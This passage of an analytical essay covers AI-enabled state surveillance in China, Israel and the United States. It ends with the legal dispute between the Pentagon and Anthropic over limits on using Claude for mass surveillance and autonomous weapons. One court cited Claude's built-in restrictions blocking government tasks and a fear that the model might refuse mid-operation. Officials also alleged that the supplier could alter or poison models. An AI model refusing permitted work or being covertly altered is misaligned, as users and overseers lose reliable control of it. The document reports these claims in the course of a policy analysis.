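Officials who expected punishment for bad news changed the harvest figures at the first two of the five stages, collecting and recording, before anyone in Beijing could interpret them. A skilled analyst or an AI oracle might have noticed that no field produces 45 kilograms of rice per square metre, but would still have needed another source to find out the real yield.

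More accurate figures may have existed. Xue Muqiao, a former director of the National Bureau of Statistics, recalled in his memoirs that he had advised the heads of provincial bureaus to report whatever would please their provincial leaders. He also told them to keep the genuine figures to themselves in case the central government later asked for them.

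## Digital surveillance in China

China's government is probably the closest existing case to a ruler with an AI oracle. Many observers regard China as the most heavily watched country, and since the 2010s its police have used AI to interpret what they collect. Much of what the police know comes from machines, such as identity-card readers, phone networks and cameras, so local officials have fewer chances to alter it on the way up than they had with the harvest figures of 1958. Those figures passed through village, commune, county and provincial officials, who all had reasons to change them.

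### The Golden Shield

The Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998, and the central government began funding it in 2001. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) describes how the project grew. The first phase, completed in 2005, linked local databases that held each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household. A separate database listed people who the police thought might threaten social or political stability. Scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations, airports and ticket offices read people's identity cards and passed on their whereabouts.

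Petitioners are people who travel to a higher authority to complain about a local one. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a petitioner on the blacklist booked a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Lentz's cards in the Netherlands recorded where people lived, but the police could also use this system to see where people were about to go.

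The project also included software that searched websites, forums and social media for keywords and reported signs of unrest. The police could match internet addresses with the population database to find out who had written a post and where that person was. They could also disable websites and insert their own posts into discussions.

The second phase added street cameras. A pilot programme called the 3111 Initiative completed camera systems in four cities by 2008, in 22 more by 2010, and in another 470 counties and urban districts by 2012. The police later added facial recognition. There is no official count of cameras in China, but *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says that outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions.

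Ryan and colleagues point out that combining data from different departments and places may be harder than collecting it. Many cities have built "city brains" for this purpose. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and in 2021 it was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive in the street and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes.

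### Why better information might mean fewer public services

Xu's theory starts from the identification problem: a ruler cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones, because both hide their views. The radicals will organise protests. The moderates, who are far more numerous, also dislike the regime but are less inclined to protest and need radicals to organise them.

Arresting all of them would damage the economy and might provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. Buying off the radicals one by one would be expensive, and either side could break the agreement later. The ruler therefore resorts to co-optation, buying people's acquiescence with benefits, in this case public services open to everyone. Clinics and pensions will not satisfy the radicals, but they may keep the moderates at home, and the radicals cannot mount a large protest without them.

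Surveillance makes the radicals easier to find. Once the police can arrest the likely organisers, the moderates are much less dangerous, so the ruler has less reason to pay for their clinics.

A simplified calculation shows where the change would come. Suppose a town has *R* radicals, each arrest costs *c*, and services good enough to keep the moderates at home cost *G*. If a share *p* of the people the police arrest are really radicals, they have to make *R*/*p* arrests to catch them all. Repression is then cheaper than services when *cR*/*p* is less than *G*, or

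*p* > *cR* / *G*

In a town with 50 radicals, where each arrest costs 10,000 yuan and services cost 1 million yuan, arrests are cheaper than services if more than 50 percent of those arrested are radicals. If only 20 percent are, the police need 250 arrests, which cost 2.5 million yuan, so the town keeps its clinic. If 80 percent are, the police need about 63 arrests, which cost about 630,000 yuan.

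The ruler's ignorance therefore also benefits people who never think of protesting, because it is part of the reason they have public services such as clinics. Xu limits the theory to fairly stable dictatorships without large revenues from resources such as oil, since rulers with such revenues can afford to reward their supporters individually.

### Evidence from Chinese counties

China has about 3,000 counties and urban districts, averaging around 500,000 residents each. Their governments pay for most local services and policing out of limited budgets, and their leaders' careers depend on keeping order. The Golden Shield reached different places at different times, so Xu could use difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in counties that had the system and subtracts the change over the same period in counties that did not, which removes the effects of fixed differences between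 the two groups and of national trends. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

Xu studied spending using county budgets from 1994 to 2007, comparing about 40 prefectures (the level above counties) that had finished the first phase by 2005 with some 280 that finished later. Xu studied arrests using the camera pilots and 4,531 usable detentions from 2006 to 2017, taken from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners.

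| Outcome | Difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|
| **Spending on police, prosecutors and courts** | 4 to 12 percent higher |
| **Activists arrested per county per year** | About 0.1 more (the average was 0.13) |
| **Hospital beds** | About 2 percent fewer |
| **Grain output** | About 5 percent lower |
| **Pupils, welfare centres and their beds** | No clear difference |

Welfare spending was also about 31 million yuan per county lower than it would otherwise have been, and agricultural spending about 10 million yuan lower, while security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. These are differences in growth; services generally kept expanding in the counties with the system, but more slowly than elsewhere.

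The evidence on arrests is fairly good. The last and largest group of pilot counties had almost the same trend in arrests as other counties until the cameras arrived. The result also held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are unusually common. But the database includes only the cases that human rights groups heard about. The spending results may be biased because Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from an award the ministry gave for excellent work on the project, and ambitious police forces may have been about to get larger budgets anyway.

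Evidence that the police system displaced public services is weaker still. Xu treats farm output as a sign of government support for agriculture, but output also depends on many other things. School enrolment and welfare centres did not change. Xu argues that a shortage of money alone cannot explain the results, because counties held back more money from services than they added to security.

By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the system, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

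### Why the East German result was different

Steinert found that East German counties with more informers imprisoned fewer people. This result and the one from China both fit his theory if East Germany's rulers mainly feared overlooking opponents, while China's rulers, in most of the country, mainly want to keep repression cheap and inconspicuous.

Many Stasi informers reported on people whom officers already suspected, and their reports could clear those people. The Golden Shield instead searches the posts and journeys of the whole population, so it is more likely to reveal opponents nobody had noticed.

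Xu cites a comparison of communist Bulgaria and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, that supports the idea that the starting point matters. The Bulgarian security service's increasingly detailed information allowed it to replace mass repression with surveillance and the punishment of selected people. Saddam's government never had information of that quality about its citizens.

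One state can also treat different populations differently. In Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, the police used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help decide whom to watch and arrest. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and that officers had orders to follow the software without question. Rulers who cared about precision would have wanted officers to catch such errors. The government apparently preferred detaining innocent people to missing an opponent, and the extra data did little to protect the innocent.

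### Facial recognition and unrest

More arrests do not necessarily mean less unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that produce facial-recognition AI. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

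Police forces bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest began, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Establishing whether the technology worked is harder, because the police buy it where there is trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in local weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture. They tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

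An increase of one standard deviation in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras reduced it by about half. Additional cameras alone had no detectable effect. This suggests that the police lacked ways to interpret their footage, which is the kind of shortage an oracle would relieve.

Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random, and places that bought more AI may also have been better governed. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no such effect. The estimate of a quarter is still rather imprecise, and the researchers do not believe that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

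A year after buying the technology, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. If that continued, rulers would depend on fewer officers.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably partly because such contracts give firms access to large amounts of government data, which they can use to develop other products. Repression may therefore help fund better surveillance tools, whereas informers produced nothing the Stasi could sell.

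### Informers and neighbourhood patrols

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks people give the technology too much credit. In an interview (Cheung, 2024) about his book *The Sentinel State*, he attributes the strength of China's surveillance mainly to the Communist Party's organisation. The party has cells in neighbourhoods, factories and villages, and can call on many people who are not on the police payroll.

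Pei estimates that as many as 15 million people, or about 1.1 percent of the population, act as informants. That is close to the share of East Germans who informed for the Stasi in 1989, but most of the Chinese informants do less intensive work. The largest group reports to local party bodies, and only about 3 percent of what it supplies concerns people such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest is about what is going on in society. The police also run their own spies. A police gazette from Shaanxi province indicates that about 10 percent of these spies infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while 40 percent watch places such as stations and libraries.

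Over roughly the past decade, the government has also divided the country into grids of about 1,000 people. Each grid has an attendant who patrols it and reports problems through a phone app. Pei thinks the idea is promising, but says it is difficult to pay the attendants and combine their reports.

He considers machines easier to evade than people. A hat or mask can confuse a camera, and foil can block a phone's signal, but nobody can be sure which colleague is an informant. Some evidence counts against this view. Ryan and colleagues report that after protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in late 2022, the police traced and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Hiding from one kind of sensor is not enough if the police can combine several.

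Pei himself says technology has made China's system more powerful than the Stasi, since police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing as soon as the visitor's phone is on. He therefore disagrees with Beraja and colleagues less than it first appears. They measured what additional AI contributed to police forces that already had the party's network supporting them, so their results do not show how well AI would work without that network.

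Pei's stronger point is that the system has limited capacity. He estimates that mass surveillance programmes target between 0.76 and 0.91 percent of the population, and thinks that an increase to 2 percent could overwhelm the system. An AI oracle could easily read the files of twice as many people, but it could not visit them at home. Pei also says that the system monitors known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. The lockdown protests surprised Beijing, and they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from the capital, as officials in Leipzig had in 1989.

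Money also limits surveillance. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of funds. Cameras in dusty cities need constant cleaning and maintenance. A recession would make more people unhappy while leaving the government with less to spend on watching them.

### How citizens respond

The Stasi's informers seem to have done lasting damage to people's trust in one another, though studies disagree. Digital surveillance may do less damage. Xu ran an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities, reported in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*. Each student read about a campus issue involving digital surveillance, surveillance by people, or no surveillance.

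Reading about human spies significantly reduced the students' trust in other people and their belief in the regime's legitimacy. Reading about digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on belief in the regime's legitimacy. But reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to speak out or protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to take part. In Kuran's model of revolution, that expectation can determine whether a protest spreads.

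Xu found a similar result after a real event. In August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold. Xu compared people who answered a national survey just before the explosions with people who answered just after. The later group was less confident about speaking freely or petitioning the government, but no less trusting of other people.

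Public tolerance depends partly on what people think the surveillance is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked more than 2,000 people about four measures: cameras in public places, cameras in residential areas, phone location tracking, and monitoring of phone activity. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that the state meant to monitor the population and repress particular people, and it fell most for the more intrusive measures. Some respondents may have hidden their objections, so the true fall could be larger.

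Surveillance may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), the same researchers studied two pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people noticeably more compliant at first, but the effect faded, and adding more surveillance did not sustain it. Chen and Zhan think people revised their estimates of the risk of disobeying. If so, a ruler would have to keep punishing people to keep them afraid.

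### Language models in policing

Large language models are much closer to an oracle than facial recognition is. Besides helping to identify a person, they can summarise a case file, search video from a written description or answer an officer's question. It is hard to tell how much progress the Chinese police have made with them because, as Ryan and colleagues warn, both the agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate.

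In early 2025, many local police bureaus announced that they had adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said that its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. But *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found in October that most police applications were still pilots. Officers mainly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and local bureaus still relied heavily on manpower. The models have improved a great deal since then, so these findings may understate how much police use them now.

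According to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, police in Yunnan province used DeepSeek to develop a model that predicts risks to public safety from data on past incidents, movements of people and important venues. They move patrols in response to its warnings, such as those about theft during holidays. These forecasts are about places and are much easier to check than a forecast of which citizen will become a dissident.

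Other evidence comes from orders and plans. According to AI Directory, the Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen public purchasing documents for upgrades to the camera network. One of the new tools lets an operator type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. Such documents show what the police want, but not whether the tools work. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) likewise set out how government bodies should use large models, without recommending particular ones.

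Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, a director of the speech-technology company iFlytek said its software could infer when callers were discussing a crime indirectly. These are sales claims, and the one about motivation is especially doubtful because there is no obvious way to check a camera's reading of a person's motives.

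Official claims of success are hard to assess too. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. A national total cannot show how much of the fall was due to AI. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, agrees that the party increasingly relies on AI for internal security, but warns that this reliance might create new vulnerabilities.

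### Language models in censorship and the courts

The use of AI in censorship is much better documented. Internet companies must police their users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built systems that scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent and Baidu also sell such tools to smaller firms. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the censoring, but a sample of job advertisements from 2025 shows that companies were still hiring people to judge satire, coded language and changes in the party line. They usually paid only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. These reviewers also help to automate their own jobs by reporting the software's mistakes to its engineers.

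Chinese chatbots also apply political limits, which anyone can test. When the advocacy group Human Rights in China asked the Kimi K3 model what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, it avoided answering, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) for July. A security service could presumably use a version without these limits. If it used the restricted version, its officers could not use the model to discuss the events their rulers most want to prevent from happening again.

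China's digital surveillance has a gap in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that commercial Chinese models worked poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan, which have too few speakers to attract much investment. The state is therefore funding its own models. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing them in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its stated aims is a platform to monitor and control public opinion. A law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 makes such tools more useful to the government. It even forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law that broad. Even so, AI would have few records of what parents say at home.

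Shanghai's prosecutors use AI case-handling software known as the 206 System, which dates from 2019 and combines data from the police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access confirmed that decisions about arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defence lawyers could not examine the data or the algorithms. The prosecutors began training language models on legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025.

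The Shanghai software also recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice, or to ask for probation where it recommends prison, has to give reasons and send a form to a superior for approval. Prosecutors still make these decisions, but the procedure makes leniency more work than severity and shows senior officials which subordinates disagree with the software's recommendations.

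## Language models and government data in Israel and the United States

Shanghai's prosecutors run their software on suspects the police have already brought to them, but an AI oracle could also answer questions about people nobody has accused of anything. The closest known attempt at this is a language model that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, trained on Palestinians' intercepted conversations. In the United States, the government has been linking records that its agencies used to keep separate, and it has clashed with one of its AI suppliers over whether the supplier may forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

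### A model trained on intercepted calls

The Israeli army began looking for military uses of language models soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, later said in a public lecture that the original hope was for AI agents to read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be.

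The unit made slow progress at first, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025 as part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model, and existing models could handle only the standard Arabic used in newspapers, not the dialects people speak on the phone. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, the unit got help from reservists who worked on language models at technology companies.

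The unit trained its own model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from the surveillance of people under no suspicion. The Jerusalem Post reports that the material included Lebanese dialects. Everyday conversations were valuable for training, and one security source gave the example of a caller telling a friend to come outside because people were waiting by the school. An analyst would learn nothing from that call, but a model needs millions like it to learn how people speak. An intelligence service that trains a model therefore has a reason to keep conversations it would once have ignored.

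The Israeli army wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about particular people. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Ori Goshen, the company's co-head, said such a system could tell an officer whether two people had ever met or whether someone had ever committed a particular act. The Stasi's clerks would have had to search many files to answer a question like that.

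Neither the army nor the investigation gave an error rate for the model. Goshen warned that language models often produce answers that make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch added that the officers who use such a tool are usually not the people who built it, and that research shows such users tend to trust it more.

Lavender, an earlier Israeli system, gives some idea of what that trust can lead to. It marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the army bombed many of them at home. Officers knew that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, yet sources said that human approval had become a "rubber stamp". If the figure means that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, a list of 30,000 names would include 3,000 such people. The figure does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. Lavender was also a different kind of program from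 the language model, so its error rate does not show how often the language model is wrong.

### Arrests in the West Bank

In March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started using the large model. But it already had smaller models that transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and searched them for signs of anger or "troublemaking". The army had also used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid.

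Commanders in the West Bank could now read intercepted conversations without knowing Arabic or asking Unit 8200's language centres for them. The centres had been a bottleneck, and perhaps also a check, since a linguist who knows the dialect can tell a joke from a threat.

Sources told the investigation that the models had greatly increased the number of arrests. The sources were less concerned about accuracy than about how many people the army could now find grounds to detain. The army can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month periods on secret evidence, and a vague suspicion is often enough. One source said that a division commander sometimes wanted "100 arrests per month" in his area. Such a quota gives a commander little reason to use the models to clear people. The models were producing new suspects, whereas many of the Stasi's informers were used to test existing suspicions.

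This evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the army had other reasons to arrest more people in the West Bank after October 2023. Nobody has separated the effect of the models from that of the war. Still, the sources describe a territory where many soldiers were already present and the law required little proof. This made deciding and acting, the last two of the five stages, unusually easy, so a shortage of people who could interpret Arabic conversations may have been what limited the number of arrests.

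The records can serve other purposes too. Over a decade ago, former soldiers of Unit 8200 testified that they had monitored Palestinians with no militant connections to find material for blackmail, such as debts, illnesses or sexual orientation. A system that could search every recorded call for such secrets would make this much quicker. An intelligence source told +972 that "AI amplifies power" and said it could help track human rights activists and Palestinian building work, among other things.

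The army's spokesperson declined to answer specific questions, citing their sensitivity, and said only that professionals oversee any use of technological tools in a rigorous process meant to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

In September 2025 Microsoft ended the unit's access to some of its technology, including storage, after the Guardian revealed that the unit kept a vast collection of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft acted because storing the calls broke its terms of service, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The decision made it harder for the unit to hold so many recordings, but an army can move its data to another company or to its own machines. The decision also did not undo any training that had already taken place, since deleting recordings does not remove what a model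 has already learned from them.

### Linking federal records in the United States

Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli government, whose army watches them, while Americans can vote for their own government. Most of the records the US government holds about Americans come from ordinary dealings such as paying taxes or applying for a pension. Agencies have usually kept these records separate, partly because of privacy laws from the 1970s.

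On 20 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". He directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to all unclassified records, and to share and consolidate those records with other agencies. He also demanded "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order's stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse.

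There is a good case for part of the order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, the Treasury announced that checking payments against Social Security's full list of deaths had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. But that check needed only two databases to establish whether a person had died, while the order covered every unclassified record that might help detect fraud.

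Officials soon wanted the records for immigration enforcement as well as fraud, and several of the plans ended up in court during 2025:

| Records | Intended use | What the courts did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Social Security** | Searches for fraud by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team | A judge restricted access in March and April; the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June |
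| **Addresses held by the tax agency** | Finding people for deportation | One judge declined to stop the sharing in May; another blocked it in November |
| **Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes)** | Finding people for deportation | A judge blocked it in August for the states that had sued, then allowed basic details such as addresses in December |
| **Food stamps** | Checks on fraud and eligibility | A judge blocked the demand for data in October for the states that had sued |

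The law partly supported the administration. Congress has told agencies to give immigration officials information about noncitizens' whereabouts, and tax law allows some disclosures for criminal investigations. The courts mostly considered how far such exceptions reach and whether officials had followed the proper steps, and they did not rule that the government may never combine its records.

Critics replied that this was large-scale repurposing of information people had given for other reasons. For decades, the tax agency had encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, on the understanding that it would keep them confidential. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, estimated that undocumented immigrants paid $96.7 billion in taxes in 2022. Some of them may stop filing if a tax return can lead to deportation, much as fear of a tax bill kept Tanzanians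 off the electoral roll in 1965.

Joining records was also harder than the order implied. In June 2025 immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax agency supplied about 47,000, or less than 4 percent. A capable AI system could probably match many more by handling misspelt names and partial addresses, but it might also match the wrong people.

Voter rolls show how such mistakes arise. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records and let states search it in bulk. The Texas secretary of state ran more than 18 million registered voters through it and announced in October that 2,724 were potential noncitizens. Election officials in Travis County then found that about a quarter of the people on their part of the list had already proved their citizenship, so at most about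 75 percent of those flags were correct. Social Security records often don't show that an immigrant has since become a citizen, and better matching can't fix this when the information is missing from both databases.

### Data for sale

American agencies can also buy information they would otherwise need a judge's permission to collect. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps pass location data to brokers, who sell it to customers that include government agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for data it had bought. In 2024 the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use.

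Purchased data does not name the person each record describes, and until recently someone had to work that out. The Defense Intelligence Agency said its staff had received permission only five times in two and a half years to search Americans' location data. CEPA, a transatlantic policy research organisation, argues that a shortage of linguists and analysts has limited surveillance generally, because agencies had to decide which people were worth the effort. A language model removes much of that limit. It could compare a phone's nightly location with property records, name the phone's owner, and do the same for every phone in a city.

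Gorski and Toomey, in *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, fear that AI tools will make it easier than ever to monitor Americans' movements, searches and private associations, and want Congress to intervene. A former Pentagon official defended the current rules, telling Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that the department already had enough policy on AI to avoid a regulatory vacuum. That may be true of weapons, for which the department has detailed rules. It is less convincing for purchased data, where the main safeguard used to be the time it took to read it.

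### The terms Anthropic refused

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was partly about purchased data. Anthropic wanted to prevent the use of Claude to spy on Americans, particularly through the analysis of location and financial records, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). It also wanted to keep Claude out of weapons that choose and fire on targets without a human decision. Unlike the weapons restriction, the restriction on spying would matter even if Claude only answered questions.

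Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

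In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, also called the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic also argued that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit any surveillance that the law did not prohibit.

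Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, denied that it wanted to watch Americans. In an interview quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), he said the department was "not the FBI" and did not want to intrude on people's privacy. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software may support. Michael later told the court that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

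This worry grew after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Someone at Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the model had been used in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told a podcast he began to imagine the software refusing a request in the next fight and leaving soldiers at risk. He took this concern to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one company.

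Events then moved quickly:

- **9 January:** Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.
- **24 February:** He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
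- **26 February:** Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".
- **27 February:** About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He allowed up to six months for the Pentagon's own transition.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation, using two different laws. Michael emailed Amodei the next morning to say that they were "very close" to a deal.
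- **9 March:** Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, since each law required a different one.

The two threats of 24 February were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems and the other implied that it was essential.

### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison future versions.

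Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", that this was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and that the company had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Her order stopped the punishment but did not make Anthropic's two restrictions legally binding.

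The Pentagon's supporters thought she had missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that courts should review claims about national security. But he argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

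On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a view closer to Thayer's in the case about the second law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version.

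The case depended largely on the meaning of a few verbs in the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is a danger that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority instead took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects that on this reading an openly stated licence term can make a company a security risk.

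Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
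| **Outcome** | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| **Was Anthropic a supply chain risk?** | No | Yes |
| **Why did the Pentagon act?** | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Was the procedure fair?** | No | Yes |

The rulings do not formally cancel each other, because they concern different laws, but the courts also disagree about the facts, especially the Pentagon's motive. The evidence for retaliation is strong. Hegseth publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael was still trying to sign a contract with it after the designation, even though it was supposedly a saboteur. The majority in Washington made a reasonable point that refusing to sign a contract is different from expressing an opinion, and that a buyer may walk away when a seller refuses. But the Pentagon could have walked away without banning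 all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and Lin found no legal authority for that part of Hegseth's announcement.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

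### What the other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI signed a contract to supply the Pentagon with another model. The contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but let OpenAI keep its own safety measures. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amended version with new assurances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had an interest in criticizing a rival's contract, and his own company's restrictions had also depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

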